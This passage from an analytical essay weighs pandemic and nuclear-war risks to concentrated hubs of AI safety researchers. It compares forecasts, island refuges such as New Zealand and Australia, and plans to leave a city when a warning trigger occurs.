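For people of researchers' ages, the risk of death was small everywhere. Levin, Hanage and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19*, combined studies from many countries and estimated that the disease killed about 0.01% of infected people aged 25, 0.4% of those aged 55 and 15% of those aged 85. Their formula gives about 0.04% at age 35. If all 600 researchers in the illustration had been 35 and had caught the virus before vaccines existed, the expected number of deaths would have been 0.2. In the first three years, the disease killed about 45 per 100,000 Americans in their thirties, which is similar to the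 estimate for age 35, and about 1,500 per 100,000 aged 65 and over.

### What remote work preserved

Covid-19, like an earthquake, harmed the field mainly through disruption. Six Bay Area counties and the city of Berkeley ordered residents to stay at home from 17 March 2020, and many offices stayed closed for more than a year. That April, Myers, Tham and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 senior researchers in the United States and Europe for *Unequal effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientists* (2020). The respondents' average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Scientists who needed laboratories and parents of young children had lost the most research time, while computer scientists, mathematicians and economists reported the smallest declines.

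Machine learning research kept growing during the COVID-19 pandemic, which closed nearly every office in every hub for a year. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, met online in 2020 and received 9,467 submissions, up from 6,743 the year before. OpenAI published its GPT-3 language model in May 2020, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021. Remote work may still have done some harm, since the field was already growing fast and might have grown faster with its offices open.

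Some losses took longer to show. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2021) surveyed scientists again in January 2021 for *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists*. Research time had largely recovered, but scientists were starting fewer new projects than before, and the decline was similar across fields, including computer science. People who already worked together could carry on by video call, but new collaborations, which hubs are supposed to encourage, seem to have suffered.

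The HayWired estimates of lost jobs assume less remote work than there was during the pandemic, so they probably overstate the damage to companies whose staff can work from home. But people working from home in 2020 had electricity, water and a good internet connection, and many East Bay homes would have none of these for weeks after a large earthquake.

### A deadlier pandemic

Covid-19 was mild for people in their thirties, but the influenza of 1918 killed unusually many adults between 20 and 40. SARS, caused by a related coronavirus, killed about a tenth of its known patients in 2003. A disease that spread like Covid-19 and killed at that rate would kill researchers, and remote work could not make up for their loss.

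If a virus infected half the population and killed a tenth of those infected, regardless of age, it would kill 5% of people. A field of 1,000 researchers would lose 50, however many cities they lived in, and under the square-root rule its output would fall by about 2.5%. Living in London would offer no more protection than living in Berkeley. In either city, six months of stored food and the ability to stay indoors would probably protect researchers more than moving would.

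A virus like that would also threaten the services that remote work depends on. In 2020, power stations, water plants, warehouses and grocery shops kept running because their staff kept coming in. If one in ten infected workers were dying, many might stay at home, and researchers could lose power and food deliveries as well as colleagues. The work might then stop in every hub at once.

The chance of a pandemic that could destroy the field depends mostly on whether people engineer pathogens. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates elmerdata reproduces, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent) within 100 years at one in 10,000 from a natural pandemic and one in 30 from an engineered one. He describes these numbers as his own degrees of belief rather than measurements. If he is roughly right, most pandemics that could destroy the field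 would start with a deliberate or accidental release, and someone who released a pathogen on purpose might do it in several large cities on the same day.

### Islands with closed borders

Some island nations could stay free of a severe pandemic. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, by the New Zealand public health researchers Boyd and Wilson (2020), compares 20 island states, all with more than 250,000 people and no land borders, on nine measures of location, population, resources and society. Australia scored highest, followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the other 17 well behind. The idea is that such a country could keep the disease out and still have enough food, energy and skilled people to rebuild afterwards.

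To keep a pandemic out, an island also needs a government that can close its borders before the disease arrives, a factor that Boyd and Wilson noted their ranking left largely unexplored. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from the 1918 influenza pandemic. The governor of American Samoa kept ships out or quarantined them, and nobody in the territory died of the influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a steamer from Auckland with sick passengers aboard, and the disease killed more than a fifth of the population. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008), in *Protective effect of maritime quarantine in South Pacific jurisdictions*, found that the four Pacific jurisdictions with strict quarantine delayed or escaped the influenza and had lower death rates than those without it.

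Covid-19 produced the same contrast. New Zealand closed its border to nearly all foreigners on 19 March 2020, and by the end of 2021 it had recorded about one Covid-19 death per 100,000 people. Australia, which closed its border a day later, had about nine. The United Kingdom, also an island state, kept its borders mostly open and had more than 200. New Zealand's rate rose to 50 only after it had vaccinated most adults and let the virus in, so the closed border gave it time to vaccinate people before the virus spread widely.

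A hub of AI safety researchers in Australia or New Zealand would protect against pandemics in a way that a hub in Boston or London would not, but only if the researchers already lived there. During COVID-19, New Zealand's citizens had a right to return, but they had to spend two weeks in a government quarantine hotel, and there were so few rooms that many waited abroad for months. Someone without citizenship or residence who planned to fly in at the first news of an outbreak would have found the border shut.

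The refuge would also need enough people to be useful. If 100 of 1,000 researchers lived there and everyone else had to stop working, the square-root rule implies that the field would keep about a third of its output. The pandemic would also stop most AI company staff from working, which would make safety research less urgent until the companies recovered. In the many years without a pandemic, the refuge's researchers would be a 12-hour flight from California, and their working day would barely overlap with London's.

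## Nuclear war

A nuclear weapon exploding over a hub could kill most of the people in it, unlike an earthquake or a pandemic as mild as Covid-19. A war between nuclear powers could also hit San Francisco, London and Washington on the same day, so researchers spread among those cities might all die.

The probability of nuclear war is much harder to estimate than that of an earthquake. Only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, in 1945, against an enemy that had none. Because there has never been a nuclear exchange, forecasters usually break the question into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results.

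### Samotsvety's forecast of March 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many effective altruists wondered whether to leave large cities. Samotsvety (2022), a group that had won the first two seasons of a forecasting tournament, estimated a Londoner's chance of dying in a nuclear explosion within a month. Five of its members and three outside forecasters gave estimates between 6 and 10 March, and the combined figures leave out the highest and lowest.

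| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| NATO and Russia have a nuclear exchange that kills someone within a month | 0.067% |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% |
| An informed person fails to get out first | 25% |
| Someone still in London dies | 78% |

Multiplying these gives 0.0024%, or about 24 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). For someone who expects to live another 50 years, this risk shortens life by about ten hours on average. Samotsvety thought the lost work and hassle of leaving would outweigh that for most people.

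Samotsvety estimated the risk at 12 to 16 micromorts for San Francisco and most other large cities without military bases. If all 600 researchers in the earlier illustration had lived in San Francisco, the expected number of deaths among them that month would have been 0.007 to 0.010. Almost certainly none of them would have died, but there was a roughly one in 15,000 chance that a weapon would hit the city and kill most of those who had stayed.

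Samotsvety assumed that three in four informed people would leave in time, which is plausible for someone who follows the news closely and has somewhere to go. If nobody left, the risk in San Francisco would be four times as high, at 48 to 64 micromorts, and expected deaths among the 600 would be 0.03 to 0.04 for the month. Had the danger stayed at that level for a year, expected deaths would have been 0.35 to 0.46.

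If the field loses ten years of work with each death, the expected loss is 12 to 15 hours a year per researcher, or three to four hours if most people escape. The earthquake estimate was three to 22 hours. So even at the level of danger Samotsvety estimated in March 2022, a Bay Area researcher's expected loss of work from nuclear war was about the same as from earthquakes, but nearly all of it came from a small chance of losing hundreds of people at once.

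### Why others thought the risk was higher

Three people who used similar steps arrived at much higher figures for London that spring.

| | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Filan | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war between NATO and Russia within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| A weapon hits London | 18% | 65% | 25% | 23% |
| Fails to get out | 25% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Dies if still there | 78% | 78% | 50% | 50% |
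| Risk of death in micromorts | 24 | 370 | about 100 | about 100 |

The highest figure comes from a critique that Scoblic and Rosenberg published at the end of March. J. Peter Scoblic, who made the estimates, studies nuclear strategy at the think tank New America and had worked on the US Senate's approval of New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian warheads. Daniel Filan, one of the eight forecasters, also wrote up his own estimate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of nuclear war at 0.85% for the year. The table gives 0.17% because he thought about a fifth of the year's risk fell in the first month.

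Filan and Mowshowitz differ from Samotsvety mainly on the chance of nuclear war. Filan started from seven decades without a nuclear exchange, then raised his estimate because crises as serious as the one over Ukraine had been rare. Mowshowitz thought NATO's conventional forces were so much stronger than Russia's that only Russia would have a reason to use a nuclear weapon first. Both thought a Londoner had an even chance of surviving an attack. Mowshowitz reasoned that someone worried enough to consider leaving would also have learned where to take shelter.

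Scoblic's estimate of the chance of nuclear war is only about 1.5 times Samotsvety's. He differs more on the chance that the war reaches London, which he puts 3.6 times as high, and the chance that people fail to get out, which he puts 2.8 times as high.

Samotsvety and Scoblic disagree about the risk to London because they disagree about how likely leaders are to keep a nuclear war limited. Samotsvety expected Russia to begin by using a tactical nuclear weapon, one meant for battlefield use, against a military target, and to keep talking to Washington. An attack on London would invite much stronger retaliation, since Britain has nuclear weapons. Scoblic answered that an 18% chance of the war reaching London means an 82% chance of containing it, and strategists have argued about containment since the early Cold War without settling the question. Russian doctrine also counts administrative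 and political centres as targets, and London is one. Scoblic cited John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said after a 2018 exercise that it "ends the same way every time", in global nuclear war. But an exercise designed to rehearse nuclear war is weak evidence of what leaders would choose.

Later work hasn't settled the question. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts and forecasters estimated at three workshops how hypothetical crises with Russia, China or North Korea would develop. About two-thirds of the individual forecasts implied that a nuclear war would most likely stop after the adversary's first use in its own region, and that an attack on an American state was the least likely outcome. This favours Samotsvety's view, but the workshops counted even a test explosion outside the attacker's territory as nuclear use, and it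 is much easier to stop after a test than after a strike that has killed NATO soldiers.

Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere replied to Scoblic on behalf of Samotsvety. They first argued that their readers could leave, since some had already decided which events would make them go, and that this alone explained a threefold difference. Scoblic agreed that people who left before a nuclear war began would have much better odds of surviving, but he questioned how many would stay away from London for months.

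The second point concerned the normal risk of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. Luisa Rodríguez had averaged earlier estimates and found 0.38% a year. Yagudin and Sempere preferred a geometric average, which gives a few very high estimates less weight, and got 0.13%. They thought this could explain another factor of 1.5 to 3. But Scoblic had built his forecast differently, by multiplying a 5% chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year by a 25% chance that it would turn nuclear. The change in averaging method is therefore a weaker objection to his figure than the point about escape, although he accepted that it would lower his estimate a little.

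They also rejected the idea that total uncertainty about escalation means a 50% chance of it. With four possible outcomes, such as an accident, a war confined to Ukraine, a war confined to Europe and an attack on London, total uncertainty would mean 25% for each. Scoblic replied that the answer depends on how one lists the outcomes. Someone could make all-out war look very unlikely by splitting a limited war into ten varieties, without learning anything about all-out war.

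If the points about escape and averaging were both right, Scoblic's estimate would fall from 370 micromorts to between 45 and 90. Most of the remaining difference from Samotsvety's estimate of 24 comes from the dispute about containment, which no one has evidence to resolve.

### The October 2022 update

By October 2022, Ukraine was retaking territory and Russia had annexed more of the land it occupied. Samotsvety then re-estimated the risk with seven forecasters and a new set of steps that began with Russian nuclear use in Ukraine.

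| Step | Up to a month for each step | Up to a year for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear war then spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| A weapon then hits London | 14% | 23% |
| All three happen | 0.02% | 0.36% |

In March, the chance of a strike on London within a month was 0.012%. The October figure of 0.02% covers up to three months, so the two sets of steps aren't quite comparable. The 0.36% covers up to three years. If San Francisco's risk was again 1.5 to 2 times lower, its chance of a strike over those three years was 0.18% to 0.24%.

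The individual forecasts behind these combined figures differed enormously. The seven forecasters' monthly estimates ranged from 0.1% to 27% for Russian nuclear use, from 0.001% to 30% for the war spreading, and from 0.2% to 99.85% for London. The March estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. The combined figure of 24 excluded those two extremes, and including them would have lowered it to 3.1.

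The method also gave inconsistent answers. When the forecasters were asked directly for the chance of a strike on London in October, their combined estimate was 0.066%, about three times the step-by-step figure. The direct estimate should have been lower, because it covered one month instead of up to three. Sempere thought a threefold difference was fairly normal for events this unlikely. For choosing a city, these numbers are therefore reliable to within a factor of ten at best.

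*Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports that professional forecasters outside the group, at the prediction site Metaculus, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia in 2022 at 0.35%. This meant each side launching at least 100 warheads at the other or its allies, so such a war would probably hit several hubs. The 0.35% falls between the yearly chances of a strike on London implied by Samotsvety's March figures (0.14%) and Scoblic's (about 0.8%).

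### Moving between London, San Francisco and Washington

London, Washington and the Bay Area would all be likely targets in a general war with Russia. London and Washington have political leaders and command centres, and the Bay Area has a large population, major ports and a large share of American industry. Samotsvety gave no figure for Washington, but its lower estimate for most cities did not apply to those with military bases. A researcher who moved from Berkeley to Washington would probably face at least as much risk as one in London.

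Moving half of a 600-person San Francisco hub to London could raise the field's expected loss. Suppose the yearly chance of a strike is 0.08% for San Francisco and 0.145% for London, roughly Samotsvety's March figures, and every war that hits San Francisco also hits London. Suppose also that a strike kills 78% of the researchers in a city, the loss lasts ten years, and the square-root rule holds. The expected loss each year is then 0.22% of a year's output if the whole hub stays in San Francisco and 0.30% if half of it moves, because the move exposes 300 people to wars that would hit only London.

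The calculation leaves out escape, and Samotsvety's steps covered only war between NATO and Russia. A war with North Korea or China, or a single missile launched by mistake, might hit the American West Coast but spare Britain, in which case a London hub would keep working. Nobody has a usable probability for such events. In one of the Carnegie Endowment's China scenarios, participants' estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by a factor of 10^20.

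A single weapon might not destroy the whole Bay Area hub. In an online simulator, Scoblic needed a one-megaton explosion in the air to kill 78% of the 1.6 million people in central London. Such an explosion causes severe burns up to about seven miles away, and Berkeley is further than that from downtown San Francisco. Most researchers in Berkeley would probably survive one weapon over San Francisco, though fallout and the collapse of local services would stop their work. In a general war, Russia would have enough warheads to hit both sides of the bay.

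### Which places are safer

A researcher who wanted protection from a general war would have to leave the main hubs for somewhere with no military or political importance. Kitchener and the small American towns suggested by the commenter who urged MIRI to leave Berkeley mostly fit that description, but towns near the missile silos of Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming do not. Scoblic notes that the United States keeps these missiles partly as a "nuclear sponge", to make an enemy use up many warheads on them.

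Oxford and Cambridge are less safe than they look because both are within 30 miles of military sites. Oxford is near Aldermaston, where Britain develops its nuclear warheads, and Cambridge is near American air bases in Suffolk. Scoblic thought that if Russia attacked Britain but still hoped to limit the war, it might first target military sites like Aldermaston and the Scottish naval base for Britain's nuclear submarines. In that case, a researcher in Oxford might face more immediate danger than one in London.

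People who survived the explosions might still starve. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and shorten or wipe out growing seasons, an effect known as nuclear winter. Boyd and Wilson analyzed which islands could get through a nuclear winter, using published crop models for three amounts of soot. The smallest would follow a war between India and Pakistan, and the largest an all-out war between NATO and Russia. The table shows how much of its food production each country would lose.

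| Country | 5 million tonnes of soot | 27 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 59% | 99% |
| Russia | 14% | 73% | 99.7% |
| China | 13% | 59% | 97% |
| France | 4% | 30% | 98% |
| Iceland | 13% | 41% | 70% |
| New Zealand | 2% | 18% | 58% |
| Australia | 0% | 11% | 27% |

The last column is close to a worst case. Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. One estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is about 30 million tonnes, with a range of 14 to 66 million, which would put the likely losses nearer the middle column. The United States feeds much of its grain to animals, so rationing could make up for part of a 59% loss.

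Australia and New Zealand do best because the ocean around them moderates the cold and because they normally grow far more food than they eat. Of the 38 island countries in the data, only five would still produce at least 2,200 calories per person a day in the worst case: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia could feed 85 million people on top of its own population, and New Zealand about 4 million. (These figures come from the version that Boyd and Wilson first posted. The published paper revised some numbers but kept the conclusions.)

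New Zealand's main weakness is its reliance on imported fuel, machinery and spare parts, not its food supply. Boyd and Wilson warn that without trade, its tractors, lorries and power grid could fail one after another, reducing the country to something like eighteenth-century farming. Australia would be better placed because it produces more than three times the energy it uses, while New Zealand produces about three-quarters. But Australia hosts American military facilities, including the Pine Gap intelligence base near Alice Springs, which might make it a target.

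Australia and New Zealand, the two countries that would protect researchers best in a severe pandemic, are also among the safest in a nuclear war. A group in Sydney or Auckland is therefore better insurance than one in London or Washington, though researchers who survived there might have no working data centres, and there might be little AI left that needed safety work.

### The risk in 2026

Recent estimates mostly cover the whole world. In a survey presented at the Harvard Belfer Center's seminar *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people by 2045. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave 1%. Spread over about two decades, these figures come to roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

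Not all of that risk applies to the Bay Area, since a war between India and Pakistan could kill 10 million people without any weapon hitting the region. But the survey left out smaller attacks, such as a single weapon on San Francisco. Samotsvety's March 2022 figures imply a yearly risk to San Francisco of 0.07% to 0.10%, and Scoblic's would imply 0.4% to 0.5%. The 0.2% in the earlier illustration is therefore higher than most estimates but well within the range of serious ones.

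Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy professor at Harvard, points out that even a one in 1,000 yearly chance of nuclear war adds up (Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*). It comes to about 1% over a decade and 5% over 50 years.

Bunn also lists recent crises that came close to nuclear war. In 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones, the first fighting on that scale between two nuclear-armed countries. During the war in Ukraine, American agencies thought there was a 50% chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if a Ukrainian offensive threatened Crimea. Russia hasn't used one in more than four years of war. That is only weak evidence for the lower forecasts, because Samotsvety's 16% forecast for the year after October 2022 already implied that Russia probably wouldn't.

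The treaties that kept the American and Russian arsenals predictable have mostly lapsed. New START, the last limit on the two countries' long-range warheads, expired in February 2026. Russia could now deploy more of them, which slightly weakens the argument that it would run out of warheads before targeting small towns. The Swedish arms research institute SIPRI (2026) estimated that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, 4,012 of them deployed.

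Tension between Russia and NATO rose again in November 2026. Three Russian missiles landed in Poland, and a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian cargo ship that then drifted into Finnish waters. A week after the missiles, a senior Russian diplomat accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war" (Lemon (2026), in *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO*). Jared Kushner, an American peace envoy, said the same week that Putin had promised not to use nuclear weapons. Forecasters can learn little from either statement, since Russian officials have made nuclear threats throughout the war and have let Ukraine cross several of their stated red lines. The missiles in Poland matter more because deaths on NATO territory could start conventional fighting between NATO and Russia. Scoblic thought there was a 95% chance that such fighting would come before any nuclear exchange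 between them.

### AI companies as military targets

AI facilities have become targets in conventional war. On 1 March 2026 Iran attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain (Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*). About a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets in the Gulf. The March attack may be the first time a state deliberately struck commercial data centres to weaken an enemy's military and intelligence work, according to a Guardian report cited in Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*.

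In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries would sabotage any rival that tried to seize a decisive lead in AI. They would start with espionage and cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, bomb data centres, though the three thought bombing unlikely, according to Kutuzov. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* predicts that governments will come to see AI laboratories themselves as threats to their power once AI systems gain abilities such as superhuman hacking.

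Most of this discussion is about data centres and power supplies, which are often far from the offices where researchers work. Distance also protects American sites. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that being inside the United States or China shields data centres from all but the most aggressive attacks. But Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes experts who think American sites could be vulnerable to physical strikes or hacking. A country trying to slow an American AI company would have little reason to start with a nuclear attack on San Francisco, because the United States would almost certainly retaliate in kind.

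AI probably adds little to the Bay Area's nuclear risk for now. If a government came to see AI companies' staff as targets, moving researchers to London would not help much, since the leading companies have offices there too.

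## Leaving on a warning instead of moving for good

In its low estimates for London and San Francisco, Samotsvety assumed that three in four informed people would get out before an attack. If that is right, researchers can avoid most of the nuclear risk without giving up their hub. They would decide in advance which events, called triggers, should make them go, and leave for a few weeks if one happens.

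A plan to leave on a warning imposes almost no burden in years when nothing triggers it, while living apart imposes some burden every year. The plan doesn't help with disasters that come without a warning, such as earthquakes.

### From an email list to a forecasting team

Ben Landau-Taylor wrote an early version of the plan, *What to do if nuclear war seems imminent*, by March 2022, when Adamson's guide linked to it. He advised people in likely target cities to fly to New Zealand if tensions between nuclear powers became extreme, and to stay for days or weeks until they eased. Experts he spoke to thought it implausible that anyone would attack New Zealand, and it exports food. He advised anyone who couldn't get abroad to drive to a small town far from any target and dig a fallout shelter. He suggested the Modoc Plateau, in the far north-east of California, for people in the Bay Area.

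He asked only for a valid passport as preparation, because Americans, Canadians and most Europeans could get a visitor's visa on arrival. Since October 2019 most of them have had to apply online for a travel authority first, which can take up to 72 hours, so anyone relying on this plan should apply before there is a crisis.

Landau-Taylor did not name a trigger for leaving. He thought the right moment would probably be obvious, and he offered to email anyone who signed up if he decided to go himself. He also told readers to accept false alarms. He thought people who could afford it would have been right to leave their cities during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, even though no war followed.

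*Nuclear Preparedness Guide* (Adamson, 2022) offered readers more specific triggers for leaving: Landau-Taylor's email, threats from the leaders of nuclear countries, a non-nuclear war between nuclear powers, or a coup or government collapse in a nuclear power.

Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, posted a list on Facebook of events that might justify leaving London. It probably dates from March 2022, since a reply uses a risk estimate from 6 March. That month, Samotsvety (2022) advised against evacuating. In its October update, Samotsvety still thought that leaving London for one to three months was not worth it for most readers, though the decision was closer than in March. But it recommended leaving major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, which it thought would raise the risk about tenfold.

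On 14 June 2025, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum took up relocation triggers again and added pandemics. It asked readers to think about what they would do if a nuclear weapon went off in Ukraine, or if a new disease spread like Covid-19 but killed more people. For a list of possible triggers, it referred them to Sentinel, a group that includes forecasters from Samotsvety and tries to spot global catastrophes early. According to its own history, Sentinel grew out of ALERT, the Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team. Subscribers to its weekly newsletter are supposed to get an emergency message if a particularly worrying trigger occurs. This works like Landau-Taylor's email list, except that a team of forecasters decides when to send the message.

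A companion post, *NZ welcomes you*, offers to put visitors in touch with New Zealanders who might have a spare room. In a pandemic, the warning to leave would have to come very early, since New Zealand closed its border only eight days after the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic.

### Who actually left in 2022

Many people thought about leaving. In late February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, one forum member wrote about considering working from Morocco for a while with a few friends. The group wanted a move that was cheap and easy to reverse. They worried that Britain and France, as nuclear powers, might be hit early, and that panic would then make it hard to get out. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Ukraine Post #8* partly to find out whether the risk was high enough to justify leaving.

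On 4 March 2022 the Boston-area blogger Jeff Kaufman asked readers, in *Higher Risk of Nuclear War*, whether any level of escalation would make them leave a major city. Nine days later, in *War-prompted Disaster Planning*, he reported what his household had done. He had read about how countries choose targets and looked at fallout maps, but found nothing of high quality. He concluded that Boston was probably far down the list of targets in an attack on military sites, but less so in an attack on cities.

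By October some people had firm plans. One Bay Area resident had estimated that each hour of delay after a nuclear explosion in Ukraine would carry a six in a million chance of death, reducing the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by about two hours. On that estimate, it made sense to leave even in the middle of the night. The same person allowed one to three hours for packing and checking on friends, and advised others to choose a refuge beyond the reach of a 50-megaton bomb. Another participant noted that the largest weapons in Russia's arsenal were closer to one megaton. Another resident, in San Francisco, expected to leave for a few weeks if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon.

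Nobody who left a hub that year seems to have published a first-hand account. Some may have left quietly, or just taken a long holiday. But most of the October plans were to leave if Russia used nuclear weapons, which it never did, so the people who made them had no reason to go. The record is therefore good evidence that people in this community take nuclear risk seriously enough to plan for it, but almost no evidence of how many would leave in time.

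### What leaving is worth in hours of work

William Kiely, another effective altruist, replied to Wiblin's list with a calculation. He took a risk of 16 micromorts for a month in London, an early figure that Samotsvety's published estimate later put at 24. If someone has 60,000 hours of valuable work left in their career, then

16 ÷ 1,000,000 × 60,000 = 0.96 hours

If the only reason to stay alive is the work, leaving London for a month is worthwhile only if the researcher loses less than an hour of work, or 0.6% of a working month. Finding a place to stay would take longer than that. Using the published figure of 24 micromorts instead raises the limit to about an hour and a half.

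Two adjustments raise the limit a little. Someone who would stay in London whatever happened faced four times the risk, equivalent to nearly six hours of work. Because of diminishing returns, the field also loses about a fifth more from each death in a disaster that kills 600 researchers than it would from a single death. Neither adjustment makes a month away from the office worthwhile for the sake of the work.

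Kiely also estimated the value of leaving in dollars. He assumed a person would pay $10 to $100 to avoid one micromort, which values a life at $10 million to $100 million. Leaving for a month was then worth $160 to $1,600. He thought nine of Wiblin's triggers would each at least double the risk, raising that to $320 to $3,200, so he agreed with Wiblin that people whose productivity wouldn't suffer should go. For people who would be less productive away, even $3,200 is only about $20 for each of the month's 167 working hours, and he thought many organisations would gladly pay that to keep an employee fully productive. Someone who pays $100 to avoid a micromort purely to protect their work is paying to save 0.06 hours of expected work, or about $1,700 an hour, so they should also be willing to pay $20 an hour to stay productive.

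Kiely acknowledged that most people also want to stay alive for reasons other than their work, and that a survivor's work might be worth more after a nuclear war. For someone with 50 years to live, a risk of 16 micromorts is an expected loss of about seven hours of life, so a researcher who can easily work elsewhere might sensibly leave for personal reasons even when the field gains nothing.

### Piper's warning about overreaction

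In October 2022 the journalist Kelsey Piper predicted that if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, effective altruists would lose more from trying to avoid the danger than from the danger itself. She thought the same had happened with Covid-19. Nobody she knew socially had died of the disease, but she knew of a healthy person in their twenties or thirties who had died after being too scared of it to seek medical help. Many others had lost a lot of productivity and happiness.

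She expected people to flee to places with bad internet and spend their days following the news, while their most capable organisers worked on getting broadband to remote parts of northern California or northern Britain. Months might pass before it was clear that things had settled down. She estimated that each person would lose between 100 and 1,000 hours by fleeing, though she thought careful planning could bring this below 100.

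Whether that is too much depends on how far the risk would rise. Piper multiplied the risk by six because Samotsvety gave a 16% chance of Russian nuclear use within a year, and 1/0.16 is about six. She couldn't see where Samotsvety's factor of ten came from. Samotsvety's monthly chance of 5.3% would give a factor of 19, so ten is a reasonable compromise between six and 19.

A more direct estimate multiplies Samotsvety's October figures for the monthly chances that the war spreads beyond Ukraine and then reaches London, which gives 0.36%. If 78% of those still in the city died, the risk would be about 2,800 micromorts, and on Kiely's assumptions a researcher there would lose 170 hours of work in expectation. San Francisco's risk was 1.5 to 2 times lower, so a researcher there would lose roughly 85 to 110 hours of work, or 620 to 820 hours of life.

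The work alone would therefore barely cover the bottom of Piper's range, though most people who also valued the rest of their lives would have good reason to go. The plan to leave in the middle of the night assumes a risk of six micromorts an hour, which would add up to San Francisco's entire risk within about two weeks, so the two figures are consistent only if nearly all the danger comes at the start. Other people's estimates were far higher. One commenter thought there was a 25% chance of a strike on San Francisco if Russia used a nuclear weapon, which is high enough that nobody should stay, while Samotsvety's yearly steps imply a little over 1%.

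These calculations all compare leaving at once with staying whatever happens. Piper objected that the real alternative is to leave slightly later. American officials had predicted the invasion by December 2021 and had known its details, so she expected them to notice if Russia was preparing to go further. She would leave San Francisco if they said Russia was preparing a first launch, if the United States used a nuclear weapon, if Russia attacked a city such as Kyiv with one, or if Russia declared war on NATO. She accepted that tactical use could be a reasonable trigger for some people, depending on how easily they could leave. If a later warning would come in time to act in two cases out of three, leaving at the first explosion saves a San Francisco researcher only 30 to 40 hours of work compared with waiting for that warning.

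She also thought most people didn't need to go far. She considered Washington, New York and San Francisco among the likeliest American targets, and thought Americans who lived elsewhere shouldn't bother leaving unless they were next to a nuclear base. San Franciscans could go to Santa Rosa, about 50 miles north, which she thought would be nearly as good as the mountains or Eugene, Oregon, and much less disruptive. This advice is sensible against a single weapon but weaker against an all-out Russian attack, since Santa Rosa has about 175,000 people and would be a much likelier target than the small towns that the commenter on Adamson's guide preferred. The Rodgers Creek Fault also runs through the city, so it would be a poor general refuge.

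### Would there be a warning?

Much of the case against relying on triggers came from a commenter on *Nuclear Preparedness Guide*, the same one who wanted MIRI to leave Berkeley because a war might start without warning. China was moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, as Russia and the United States already could, and the commenter thought this had raised the risk of an accidental war by at least half.

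Samotsvety's forecasts give a rough idea of how much risk people would still face if they waited for a trigger before leaving. The forecasters' direct estimate for a strike on London in October 2022 was 0.066%, but it fell to 0.006% if Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine that month. So leaving London once Russia used one would have avoided about nine-tenths of the risk, provided there were at least a few days before the attack on London. The 0.006% figure is uncertain, since individual answers ranged from 0.000001% to 0.125%. One forecaster thought most of the risk of a wider nuclear war came from false alarms, whether or not Russia used a weapon in Ukraine. But another noted that tension makes such accidents more likely, so leaving during a crisis also avoids some of the risk from accidents.

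In a calm year, a much larger share of the remaining risk would come without warning. Unlike a permanent move, a plan to leave on a warning does not protect against that share.

People who wait for a warning still have to get out. Those flying abroad must first reach a large airport, often in or near the city they want to leave, and the commenter expected flights to sell out and roads to jam. Landau-Taylor thought flights would probably be available, because there seem to have been no large evacuations during the Cuban Missile Crisis despite alarming headlines. But when Russia announced its partial mobilisation in September 2022, direct flights from Moscow to Istanbul and Yerevan sold out within hours. The buyers faced an immediate personal threat, which Londoners might not feel after an explosion in Ukraine, but a small fraction of a city's residents is enough to fill its planes.

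Someone who can drive to a nearby town avoids the airport problem. One San Francisco resident argued for leaving before everyone else, because being stuck in a car during an attack is worse than sheltering in a basement. Piper replied that this was a reason to book a house early but not to live in it, which doesn't quite answer the point about traffic. The resident also thought there was at least a 1% to 5% chance that a war would escalate much faster than people expected, leaving no time to act on a later trigger.

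### False alarms and the return home

Warnings can also come too often. *RFC WWIII*, written on LessWrong after the invasion, asked how soon the next crisis would come even if this one ended well. Its author leaned towards the short end of a range from one year to a hundred.

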